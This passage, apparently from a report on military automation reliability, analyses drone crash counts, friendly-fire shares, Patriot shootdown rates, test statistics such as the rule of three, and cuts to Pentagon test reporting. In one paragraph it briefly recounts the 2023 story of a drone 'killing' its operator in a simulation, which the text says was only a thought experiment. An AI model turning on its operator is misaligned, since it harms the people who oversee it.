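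Recent Air Force figures may show this problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports 11 Class A mishaps for fiscal 2026 up to late May, a record low rate for the decade. It also reports 14 Air Force aircraft destroyed so far in 2026, partly because of the war with Iran. A mishap that destroys an aircraft is normally Class A, so either some mishaps destroyed more than one aircraft or the count leaves out some of the losses.

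### Accident rates since 2024

The Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (November 2025) drew on internal Pentagon figures sent to Congress. The rate of Class A mishaps was 55% higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier, and the Marine Corps's rate had nearly tripled. The article cited several high-profile crashes in 2025 as a sign that the trend might be continuing.

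Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 39 Class A aviation mishaps across the services in 2025, the fewest since 2021. The 2024 count was 54, the most since 2018. In 2025 the Air Force had its lowest number in a decade and the Army equalled its ten-year low. Judging the year by its most memorable crashes therefore gave the wrong impression of the services as a whole, an example of salience bias even though accidents were being counted. The Navy was the exception, with 11 Class A flight mishaps by the time Everstine (2025) published *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*.

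The rise and the fall are both less informative than they sound, because serious accidents are rare enough for luck to change the totals considerably. Even if the underlying risk and the hours flown had been the same in 2024 and 2025, two totals averaging 46 or 47 would differ by 15 or more about one time in eight.

The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center (2025) described the Army's safety record too generously. Its newsletter reported that after an Army-wide "Safety Stand-Up" in April 2024, the Army's Class A rate for the rest of the fiscal year was 0.86, which "compares favorably" with a five-year average of 0.84. The rate was in fact slightly worse than the average. The writer probably meant that it had returned to normal after a bad start to the year, which is good news but a more modest improvement.

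Public mishap data varies by service and aircraft. The Air Force's safety centre still releases yearly counts and rates, including preliminary ones. But its public flight mishap data for the MQ-9 Reaper, its main armed drone, stopped at fiscal 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). The Army's newsletter gives rates by aircraft type. The magazine could not immediately get complete data for the Navy and Marine Corps when it compiled its 2026 article. The trend is therefore visible for crewed aircraft in the Air Force and Army, but patchier for the Reaper, the aircraft of most interest to anyone studying automation.

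### The 418 drone crashes

Accidents are better counted for drones than for the military's other automated systems, mainly because journalists did much of the counting. In June 2014, The Washington Post's *War zones* reported 418 major crashes of US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013, of which 194 were Class A and 224 were Class B. Reporters had filed more than two dozen Freedom of Information Act requests, and the services released more than 50,000 pages over about a year.

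The total is a lower bound because it excludes the CIA's drones, about 30 of which were armed, and crashes that nobody reported. In 2013 Army safety officials wrote that the Army's drones were crashing at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft, and that the true rate was even higher because commanders were not reporting many of the mishaps.

Much of the detail about the recorded crashes is missing. The military classified the country and the circumstances in 18 cases. It withheld even the dates and places of Class B crashes, saying the damage was too small to justify a public investigation.

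The British group Drone Wars UK (2019) counted 254 crashes of large military drones worldwide, 178 of them by US forces, and acknowledged that secrecy must have hidden others. This does not independently confirm the earlier count, because the group's *Drone Crash Database* lists the Post's database among its sources.

The Predator's safety record looks much worse in the Post's figures per aircraft than in those per flight hour. By 2014, 40% of the 269 Predators that the Air Force had bought had crashed in Class A accidents, and another 8% in Class B accidents. But the Class A rate had fallen from 13.7 per 100,000 flight hours in the Predator's first dozen years to 4.79 since 2009, which suggests rapid improvement.

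Both are true, because the Predator fleet was flying far more. Its hours rose from about 79,000 in fiscal 2007 to 239,000 in fiscal 2011, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. At the older rate, 79,000 hours would produce about 11 Class A accidents a year:

79,000 × 13.7 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 11

At the newer rate, 239,000 hours would also produce about 11:

239,000 × 4.79 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 11

Someone who followed only the list of crashes would have seen no improvement, although the risk per hour had fallen by about two-thirds.

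One Air Force officer told reporters it was "unfair" to think of the Predator as having a high mishap rate, because the fleet flew so much more than fighters did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He took the argument too far, because the extra flying is a good reason not to compare numbers of crashes, but mishap rates already account for flying hours. The Predator's rate at the time was about 6.6, and the Post later gave five-year rates of 1.96 for the F-16 and 1.47 for the F-15.

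Drones may compare even worse with fighters when accidents are counted per flight instead of per flight hour. The manufacturer blamed most Predator accidents on pilots' mistakes during landing, and a drone that stays up all day lands far less often per hour than a fighter does. Suppose, with invented durations, that a Predator flight lasts 20 hours and an F-16 flight lasts two. At 4.79 and 1.96 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, the Predator would have about 96 per 100,000 flights and the F-16 about four. The Predator's rate would be about 24 times the F-16's per flight, compared with about 2.4 times per hour. Both measures are valid, but a study of automatic landing should use accidents per landing.

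### Blaming the crew or the machine

Studies of how often human error or human factors contribute to drone accidents have produced widely different results. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, found human error in 18 of 56 Army accidents (32%) from fiscal 1995 to 2003. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) used Army, Navy and Air Force records and found human factors in 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the aircraft. Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues later found human factors in 133 of 221 US drone mishaps (60.2%) from 1994 to 2003. For crewed aircraft, the usual estimate is 70% to 80%.

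Some of the spread comes from real differences between aircraft. A pilot standing beside the runway controlled the Army's Hunter during takeoff and landing, using a handset like those for model aircraft. When the Hunter flew towards him, left and right on the controls were reversed. Williams found human factors in 15 of 32 Hunter accidents (47%), and in seven of those 15 the pilot had trouble landing. The smaller Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically. Only five of its 24 accidents (21%) involved human factors.

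Automatic landing may have made the Shadow safer, but these percentages can't show whether it did, because they give only each cause's share of the accidents. Williams had to add a new category for failures of the Shadow's landing system, and if that system had crashed aircraft every week, the human share would have fallen towards zero.

The rest of the spread comes from judgment and poor records. Manning and colleagues warned that other researchers might assign the causes differently, and Williams relied partly on personal judgment. Many of Williams's records were a single sentence long. The Army had only recently begun to class drones as aircraft, and had previously treated their accidents like ground-vehicle accidents. Manning and colleagues also thought some accidents might be missing because the drones had once been secret.

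Better reporting forms can increase the number of accidents recorded. The Department of the Army's *Army Accident Investigations and Reporting* (2009), as revised in February 2010, introduced a separate accident report for drones. Williams had found 74 drone accidents in the Army's database for the 15 years to April 2004. Kelley and colleagues later found 288 for 2010 to 2015. More flying must explain much of the increase, but probably not all of it.

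None of these studies counts automation failures as such, and the official rules do little to encourage it. The Department of Defense requires every mishap record to include a category, such as aviation or weapons, and codes for any human error. There is no category for automation. The services' list of human-error codes includes automation, but only as a condition that makes a person more likely to make a mistake. If a machine failed without anyone making a mistake, the record would be grouped with mechanical failures such as broken propellers and overheated engines. To count automation failures, a researcher would have to read the reports one by one.

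The Predator's stability system stops the aircraft from wobbling or spinning. In at least five crashes, the pilot had forgotten to switch it on or had switched it off by accident. In one of them, at Balad in Iraq in 2010, the crew took off without noticing red warning lights on their screens. Investigators blamed "pilot inattention". That is a fair description, but someone could also ask why the aircraft was able to take off with the system off. There was much the same disagreement over whether to blame the crew or the design of the equipment in the Vincennes case.

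Accident statistics that record only who was at fault can hide a machine's part in an accident, even when they are accurate. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, cites a study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash but were never at fault. The self-driving cars obeyed the rules of the road but did not allow for human drivers breaking them.

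Another kind of automation takes over when a drone loses its radio link to the crew. It should fly the aircraft in circles until the link returns or, if it does not, back to base. The Post found that crews had lost the link around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of the worst accidents, which would be about 50 of the 194. In some of these, the failure that brought the aircraft down may also have cut the link. Even if the automatic flying was at fault in only a fifth of them, that would make ten automation failures, more than the seven famous cases.

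On 21 July 2008, a ground station controlling three Predators over Afghanistan lost power. When power returned, two of the aircraft were circling as their software intended, and the third had disappeared. Accident records usually include only aircraft like the third, so they don't show how often the software worked. The two successes in this incident are known only because the same ground station was controlling all three aircraft.

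### Why no drone crash became famous

None of the eight works tallied earlier relies on a drone crash, which is odd given how much material the Post published. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, says this material includes an online database of the 194 worst accidents, photographs of crash scenes, transcripts of what the crews said, and a video that a Predator shot as it burned and broke apart over Iraq.

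Some drone accidents would make good stories. In September 2009 the crew of an armed Reaper lost control of it, and it flew across Afghanistan until US fighters shot it down near the border with Tajikistan. In 2010 a pilot crashed a Predator carrying a missile because she did not know it was upside down. In 2014 an Army drone crashed beside a school playground in Pennsylvania a few minutes after the children went home.

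The lack of deaths alone does not explain why the drone crashes are less famous. The Post found that no one had died in any of the 418 crashes, but nobody died in the four false missile warnings either, and those are among the most famous cases. The false warnings could have led to nuclear war, whereas the worst likely result of a drone crash was a few deaths on the ground.

Drones were also comparatively cheap, and the military expected to lose them. A Predator cost less than $4 million, and a General Atomics executive told the Post that early in the wars nobody had expected the aircraft to last very long. Many crashes had mundane causes. One Reaper crashed because of a valve that its maker had designed for industrial use, not aircraft.

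The subject of the Post's series probably mattered more. Congress had told regulators to open US airspace to drones, and the articles were about whether it would be safe to fly them over American homes. The ACLU of Texas, a civil liberties group, saw the series as a story about secrecy over domestic drones. Writers on military automation mostly want cases in which a machine picked the wrong target, not ones in which a Predator flew into a mountain, so neither debate focused on the crashes.

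The large number of drone accidents, 418, may have made them harder to remember. A person can remember a single accident as a sequence of events with a crew and a mistake, but a long list of accidents is remembered only as a statistic. The drone record is much harder to retell than any of the famous cases, but it is better evidence about military automation because it includes flight hours.

### Drones too cheap to count

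The drones in the Post's count were large. The military then owned about 10,000 drones, some as light as one pound, and the rules make it easy for the smaller ones to be left out of the statistics. Destroying a crewed aircraft is always a Class A mishap. The Pentagon sorts drones into five groups by size, and for the three smallest, whether losing the aircraft is a Class A mishap depends only on the cost, unless somebody is hurt.

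The Shadow, which belongs to the third group, cost $325,000 in the early 2000s. By cost alone, losing one would have been a Class B accident before October 2009 and is Class C now. If the Army had treated it as an aircraft in those early years, the same crash would have been Class A. The same loss could therefore fall into any of three classes, and most published rates cover only Class A.

Losing a small drone that costs less than $25,000 would not count as even a Class D mishap. The Navy would put it in Class E, along with minor damage such as a dented door. The rules also exempt damage that people expected during an authorised test, which is where many new systems fail. As militaries buy more cheap drones with more software, a larger share of their failures will fall below the thresholds, so Class A rates could improve even as automation fails more often.

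Secrecy about causes makes the gaps harder to fill. After a serious accident the military normally runs two inquiries. A safety investigation, meant to prevent the next accident, can promise witnesses confidentiality, and its findings on causes are privileged. A legal investigation produces the account that the public may see. The arrangement is defensible, because a pilot who fears punishment will say less, but it means that outsiders usually can't read the franker account of why a machine failed. In 2011 an Army Shadow hit an Air Force cargo plane over Afghanistan and tore open its wing. The Air Force gave the Post hundreds of pages from its safety inquiry but censored the official cause.

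### Friendly fire as a share of casualties

Estimates of friendly-fire casualties changed a great deal when people began to count more carefully. For years the usual estimate was about 2% of battle casualties. That figure goes back to Charles Shrader, a US Army historian, who based it in 1982 on incidents he could find in the records of earlier wars, so it left out any that were never recorded.

Later wars gave much higher shares. In the 1991 Gulf War friendly fire killed 35 of the 146 Americans who died in action, or 24%. For the major combat in Iraq in 2003, CNA gives 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%. (The total is so low that it presumably covers deaths only.)

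The obvious reading is that the old figure was badly wrong, and it probably was too low. But there is a serious objection to comparing the shares. Both of the later wars were short and one-sided, and the enemy killed few Americans. A share rises when the enemy does less damage, even if friendly fire stays the same. In 2003 there were 90 casualties from causes other than friendly fire. If there had been 900, the same 19 would have come to

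19 ÷ (19 + 900) ≈ 2%

which is Shrader's figure. A longer and harder war would also have produced more friendly fire, so the true comparison lies somewhere in between. The example shows only that 2% and 17% could both describe forces that are equally careless.

A few incidents can also account for most of such a small total. At Nasiriyah in March 2003, US A-10 aircraft attacked a company of Marines after controllers told the pilots that no friendly troops were north of a bridge. CNA estimates that American fire killed at least 10 Marines, which would be over half of the 19. Without that attack, the share would have been about 9%.

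Friendly-fire statistics also include incidents that are not automation failures. Of the three incidents CNA describes from 2003, only the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 involved an automated weapon. In the other two, A-10 pilots misidentified vehicles or acted on bad information about where their own side was. The F/A-18's pilot was the only American killed by a Patriot in that campaign, so the most-cited automation failure accounts for about one in 19 US friendly-fire casualties. The two men in the Tornado were British and would not appear in the American total.

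CNA uses these cases to argue that keeping a human at the trigger does not prevent mistakes. It adds that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, often by people. This is useful evidence because the literature mostly collects machine errors. It does not show that machines would do better, because people made nearly all the decisions to fire and so had nearly all the opportunities to make mistakes. CNA recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. That is the right comparison, but it requires the number of engagements by each, which casualty statistics do not include.

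The Pentagon's 2011 rules made US Joint Forces Command responsible for keeping a joint database of the causes of friendly-fire incidents. The Pentagon closed that command in August 2011, two months after issuing the rules, but the 2019 version of the rules still assigns it the database.

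## Test results and combat engagement rates

Casualty statistics leave out how many times a weapon fired, or could have fired, without hitting the wrong target. Testers know this number because they decide how many targets to send against a system and record the result of every trial, including the many in which nothing goes wrong.

### Failures, trials and the rule of three

The failure rate in a test is

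rate = failures ÷ trials

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, so three failures in 200 trials give a rate of 1.5%. With no failures the rate is zero, but a system that has passed 20 trials may still fail on the 21st. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offers a better estimate, the rule of three, to surgeons reporting operations without complications. If more than 30 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

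The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate could be without making a clean record very surprising. If each trial has a chance p of failing, and the trials do not affect one another, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

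After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

Live missile tests fall far short of these numbers. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons under realistic conditions. In fiscal 2013, DOT&E recorded four flight tests of Patriot and one of MEADS, a system once planned as Patriot's successor. At five flights a year, 300 clean trials would take 60 years. Simulators can supply far more trials, but a simulated aircraft behaves only in ways its programmers thought of.

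The rule also applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes how six US F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific in February 2007 lost navigation and some communications when their computers crashed at the international date line. Thousands of flights elsewhere without a failure would have given a low upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would have been wrong for this crossing.

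### Published tests of Aegis and the Sergeant York

In April 1984 the cruiser USS Ticonderoga tested the Aegis system off Puerto Rico over eight days and destroyed 10 of 11 target drones. That is a failure rate of 9%, but with only 11 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. The score also counts only missed targets, not misidentified aircraft such as the airliner that the crew of the Vincennes mistook for a fighter four years later. According to Time, GAO reviewed the testing of six weapons, including Aegis, and found the test agencies' stated findings inconsistent in all six cases.

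The Army ran a larger set of trials on the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun of the same period. In 1985, crews at Fort Hunter Liggett in California went through the steps of engaging aircraft without live ammunition, while the gun's data system recorded what they and the machine did. *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989) analysed 271 of these engagements, from 15 of the 29 valid trials. If an error had never appeared in 271 independent engagements, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 1.1%.

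But Babbitt and her colleagues used only engagements in which the crew pulled the trigger. They left out targets that the crew never noticed, or noticed but did not fire at. The data are good for comparing how quickly crews fired in different modes, and one finding was that some semi-automation had a negative effect. The data cannot show how often the gun and its crew let an aircraft through.

The live-fire results for the same gun are even harder to use. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that John Krings, the first head of DOT&E, had written to Congressman Denny Smith that the June trials had "significant" limitations. An opinion article in the paper relayed Smith's claims that an Army videotape showed the target planes making "far more than 18 passes" before they came down, and that a command from the ground might have destroyed them. Smith was a determined critic of the gun, and it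 is unclear from the article whether he was right. If he was, counting planes destroyed would give the gun a far better score than counting passes, and neither count would measure its accuracy.

The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, stopped production that August, after the Army had bought 65 of a planned 618 guns. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had found the gun's range and reliability inadequate. The cancellation cut short much of the analysis of the test data. Two months earlier, GAO had found that the Sergeant York programme had little performance information before production began, and that summaries sent to Congress omitted or misrepresented operational test results.

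For the AI target recognition now entering service, no official test since 2024 seems to have public figures for both trials and errors. The best public figures for mistaken identity still come from combat, particularly from one campaign.

### Five rates from the same two shootdowns

The Defense Science Board (2005) published a short summary of its classified study of Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's role was to stop ballistic missiles, although batteries could also fire in self-defence at missiles that home in on radars. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also fired on the British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18, which brings the total to the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. Over the 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the region.

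These figures allow at least five different failure rates, each with the same two wrong shootdowns on top.

| Denominator | Number | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft shot down by Patriot | 2 | 100% | What share of the aircraft it shot down were friendly? |
| Engagements | 11 | 18% | When a battery fired, how likely was the target to be friendly? |
| Days of deployment, all batteries together | 1,800 | 1 in 900 | How many mistakes should a commander expect from a deployment this size? |
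| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | How dangerous was Patriot to the crew of one flight? |
| Possible pairings of a battery and a sortie | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million | How often did a battery err per opportunity? |

Patriot shot down no enemy aircraft, so friendly aircraft made up 100% of the aircraft it shot down. This rate is the most alarming but the least useful, because it would have been the same however rare Patriot's mistakes were.

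The rate of 18% is more informative, but it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired as well as on how well Patriot performed. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas, and Patriot had hit them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2 ÷ 902, or 0.2%. The board noted that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. With so few real targets, even rare mistakes make up a large share of engagements. For 99% of its engagements to have been correct, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than about one friendly aircraft in 450,000 sorties, a rate about 22 times lower than its actual one.

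This may be part of why Patriot's automatic mode did so badly in Iraq. Hawley recalls an engineer at the main contractor telling him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles. In a nuclear attack, nearly everything Safeguard tracked would have been hostile, and letting a warhead through would have done enormous harm. The same chance of misclassifying an object is much less acceptable when almost every object is a friendly aircraft.

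The relevant rate for aircrew is the risk per flight, one in 20,500. That figure is probably too low, because many sorties never came near a Patriot and because the rules for firing changed during the campaign. After the Tornado's loss, Hawley writes, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a battery fired. After the F/A-18's loss, about two weeks into the 30 days, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. If sorties were spread evenly over the month, only about 20,000 flew while the batteries could still fire on their own authority, and the risk on those flights was about one in 10,000.

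The smallest rate, one in 1.2 million, relates to the board's own explanation. The board reasoned that 41,000 flights and 60 batteries could have produced millions of occasions on which a Patriot observed a friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could cause a shootdown. The arithmetic is right, but no battery can have been within range of every flight, so the true number of occasions was lower than 2.46 million. The rate also doesn't show that each part of the system was extremely reliable, because a wrong shootdown needed several things to go wrong together, and at least one of them, the friend-or-foe equipment, went wrong often.

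Two events are also too few to estimate any of these rates precisely. Chance alone could have produced two losses if the true risk per sortie was as low as one in 170,000 or as high as one in 5,700. By the same reasoning, the share of engagements against friendly aircraft could be anywhere between 2% and 52%. The number of batteries is also uncertain. The board counts up to 40 American and 22 allied units, but a statement by the U.S. Army (2004) gives 41 active-duty and 13 allied batteries, or 54. Using 54 would change the rate per day of deployment from one in 900 to about one in 800, which matters far less than the choice of denominator.

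### Why a test rate does not carry over to combat

Before the war, no affordable test could have measured a risk of one in 20,500 per flight. By the rule of three, showing that the risk was lower than that would have taken about 61,500 friendly flights without a shootdown, 1.5 times as many as in the whole campaign. Test conditions also differed from those in Iraq in ways that would have made the result misleading.

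Friendly aircraft were one of the main differences between testing and combat. In its fiscal 2004 report, DOT&E noted that Patriot's main operational test had only one flight mission simulator, which limited testing to one battery at a time. It also said that air defence testing should take place during joint exercises with many types of aircraft. A year later it was still calling for simulators to load Patriot with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The ghost track that led to the F/A-18's loss required several radars, so a test of one battery could not have produced it.

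GAO had already warned that Patriot and Aegis would enter service without fully demonstrating their capabilities under representative combat conditions, partly because the services lacked realistic targets and equipment to simulate enemy jamming.

Crews in a test also know that something is about to happen. A general at the Army's air defence school described the job in the field to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive found that operators had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Hawley adds that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 war. A test with well-prepared operators would have been a poor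 guide to the crews that commanders actually sent.

Retesting can make a system look more reliable too. Testers normally repeat trials after engineers have fixed a fault, and a Patriot software test that began in May 2012 ended the following January with a second round of these repeats. This is how testing should work, but it means that the last clean run is not a random sample of the system's performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails one trial in five and passes the test if it gets through five trials in a row. Its chance of passing is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it can try three times, and the fixes in between achieve nothing, its chance of passing at least once is

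1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

The final run alone shows five successes and no failures. Counting every trial would give an accurate success rate for this system, but would understate the reliability of a system whose faults the engineers had really fixed. Readers can judge the results only if both counts are public.

Test results can also make a system look less reliable than it is. Wood argues that testing is meant to find failures, so testers deliberately put systems in situations likely to break them. A high failure rate in such a test may overstate how often the system will fail in ordinary use, and systems do not necessarily perform worse in combat than on the test range.

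Combat figures have problems of their own. In a test, instruments record each step, and testers can repeat a trial under the same conditions. In Iraq, the rules for firing changed twice in two weeks, and the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the friendly-fire incidents had happened. The combat sample was 11 engagements, no larger than the sample in the 1984 Aegis test.

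Successes in combat are also hard to count. The Army stated that Patriot destroyed nine missiles out of nine, while the board considered eight successes certain and the ninth probable. Even if all nine were successes, a failure rate as high as 28% would still fit the record. (Nine is too few for the rule of three, so this uses the exact formula.) *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), an article on a critique by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, adds that none of the nine was a Scud, the faster missile that had given Patriot much trouble in 1991. The board accepted that the missiles were relatively slow, but thought their short range still made them somewhat demanding targets.

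Samson also objected that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles, and she singled out two. Counting those as misses would cut Patriot's score from nine out of nine to nine out of 11. Whether they belong in the count depends on Patriot's task, which the board says was to stop ballistic missiles, but a commander deciding whether troops are safe from attack would want to include them. The arguments over Patriot's performance in 1991 went further. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) reviewed two official Army studies and a rival analysis by two MIT scientists, and called the public dispute unprecedented in scale.

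Neither kind of data is enough alone, but they can be combined. Testers cannot fly 61,500 friendly sorties past a battery, but they can measure the separate steps that lead to a wrong shootdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a battery misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 200 as a missile, that the friend-or-foe check then fails one time in ten, and that the crew then fails to stop the engagement one time in ten. The overall risk would be

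1/200 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 20,000

A few hundred or a few thousand trials would be enough to estimate how often each step fails. But the combined estimate will be too low if the same conditions cause several steps to fail at once. For example, the board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with weak links to other radars and sometimes even to its own headquarters. An isolated crew is less likely to catch a mistake, and its equipment has less information to help avoid one.

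Exercises and tests had exposed weaknesses at several of these steps before 2003, and Hawley writes that some of the same kinds of incident occurred in operational tests after the 1991 war. The Army could not have predicted how often such mistakes would happen in a war, but it did not need a precise rate to know that the problem was worth fixing.

### Staff cuts and missing reports at the Pentagon's test office

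Estimates like these depend on testers finding failures and publishing them. Wood worries that public outcry discourages both. In June 2023, news outlets around the world reported that an Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation. The Air Force said no such simulation had happened, and the officer who told the story said it was a thought experiment. Wood argues that if every reported failure leads to calls to cancel a project, developers will learn to report fewer failures rather than make fewer mistakes. The Pentagon has since made changes that reduce what outsiders can learn from tests.

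On 27 May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions slowing weapons delivery.

The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff before the order, so a total of 46 afterwards was a cut of about half. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 and 30 in June, a fall of two-thirds. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), also signed by Representative Donald Norcross, cites a starting figure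 of 126 posts from the same GAO review, which makes the fall 76%. GAO's table also shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026, which reports of the cut have mostly left out.

The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. According to the letter, GAO found that remaining staff had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. For about two months they also lacked access to the central store of test data, because the order had ended contract support from the institute that managed it. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, but warned that they increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

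That phrase matters for anyone who uses DOT&E's findings to track how well weapons work. If each programme had the same chance of a reported shortfall, removing 92 of the 265 would cut the number of reported shortfalls by about a third, even if no weapon had improved. The remaining programmes may also be atypical. Warren and Norcross asked whether the services or the defence industry had helped choose which ones DOT&E dropped. If so, the programmes most likely to fail may have been dropped first, and a rate based on the rest would look too good.

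On 30 July 2026, DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) gives the department's reason, that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of US weaknesses. Readers now need a Pentagon access card, which requires an FBI background check. The reports were one of the public's two main sources of unclassified information on the state of major weapons programmes, along with a yearly GAO assessment. They include DOT&E's descriptions of Patriot's one-battery tests and the absence of friendly aircraft from its testing.

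The security argument for removing the reports has some merit, since a list of what a radar cannot do is useful to an enemy, but it is much weaker for reports that anyone could have copied for years. The watchdog group POGO (2026) found that on 17 August the files were still on the Pentagon's website and only the links to them had been removed. It has since published its own copies. POGO also argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report and public access to it.

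The practical loss is therefore mostly in future reports. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Military Times (*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026) that Congress would have much less information for deciding how to buy weapons. His example was Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that he expects to do poorly in real tests. If DOT&E's future reports stay behind the access card, the public may learn of such a system's failures only if someone leaks them or they happen in combat. Successes are less likely to stay hidden, because the Pentagon and the manufacturers have good reason to announce them.

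## Disclosure delays and estimates of hidden cases

Some failures that a military keeps quiet become public, anywhere from days to half a century later. The disclosure lag is the time between an event and the first public account of it. Lags show which kinds of failure stay hidden longest and can help estimate how many are still hidden, though such estimates need great caution.

### Twelve events and their lags

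The first six rows of the table are famous cases. The 1960 false alarm at Thule is not among them because it is unclear when the public first heard of it. The other six rows are less well-known cases, including two nuclear weapon accidents, at Goldsboro and Lakenheath.

| Event | Date | First public account | Lag | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data on NORAD's display | 9 November 1979 | By 11 November 1979 | 2 days | Leak |
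| Faulty chip at NORAD | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 | 3 days | Press report |
| Soviet satellite alarm | 26 September 1983 | 1990s | 7 to 16 years | Recollections of retired officers |
| USS Vincennes | 3 July 1988 | Same day | None | Civilian deaths |
| Patriot, Dhahran | 25 February 1991 | Same day | None | Soldiers' deaths |
| Patriot and the Tornado | 23 March 2003 | Same day | None | Allied deaths |
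| Fire under a hydrogen bomb, Lakenheath, England | January 1961 | 2013 | 52 years | Records request |
| Bomber crash, Goldsboro, North Carolina | January 1961 | Crash at once; memo on the bomb's safety switch in 2013 | None for the crash, 52 years for the memo | Crash site, then a records request |
| Computer mistake in a warning radar system | 21 June 1978 | November 2013 | 35 years | Declassification |
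| False launch report off Oregon | 3 October 1979 | 9 October 1980 | 1 year | Senate inquiry into other alarms |
| Six-second false display | 28 May 1980 | 1 March 2012 | Almost 32 years | Records request |
| USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18 | 22 December 2024 | Same day | None | Official announcement |

The dates for the NORAD alarms of November, May and June come from the National Security Archive, which said the six-second display was unknown until it posted the papers in 2012. At least one outsider, Scott Sagan, may have known about the display earlier, since one of those papers came from his files.

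### Whether the famous cases came out by accident

The idea that the famous cases became public by accident is about half right. It fits the false warnings but not the combat cases.

Nobody could have hidden the combat cases for long. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the passengers' families, the airline and the Iranian government all knew it had not arrived. The Tornado's crew were British, so the US Army could not have kept their deaths to itself. The Scud at Dhahran hit a barracks in a city where many foreign journalists were covering the war. When Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, Iran denied it for only three days. After a death, especially an outsider's, people beyond the chain of command know that something happened and want an explanation, which is usually not the case after a false alarm.

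The Pentagon did not have to announce the alarm of 9 November 1979, which became public through a leak. The Washington Post's story of 6 June 1980 about another alarm probably came from a leak too. Leaks were more likely in these cases because both alarms had sent aircraft crews into action, so many people knew about them. The alarm of 3 October 1979 mostly involved officers on a telephone line, and it seems not to have leaked. The conference of March 1980 fits this explanation less well, because Strategic Air Command changed its readiness and the news still took almost seven months to come out.

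The Soviet alarm of 1983 became public after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when a retired general, Yuriy Votintsev, and then Petrov talked about it. In 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. According to PBS, President Boris Yeltsin spoke about it publicly the next day.

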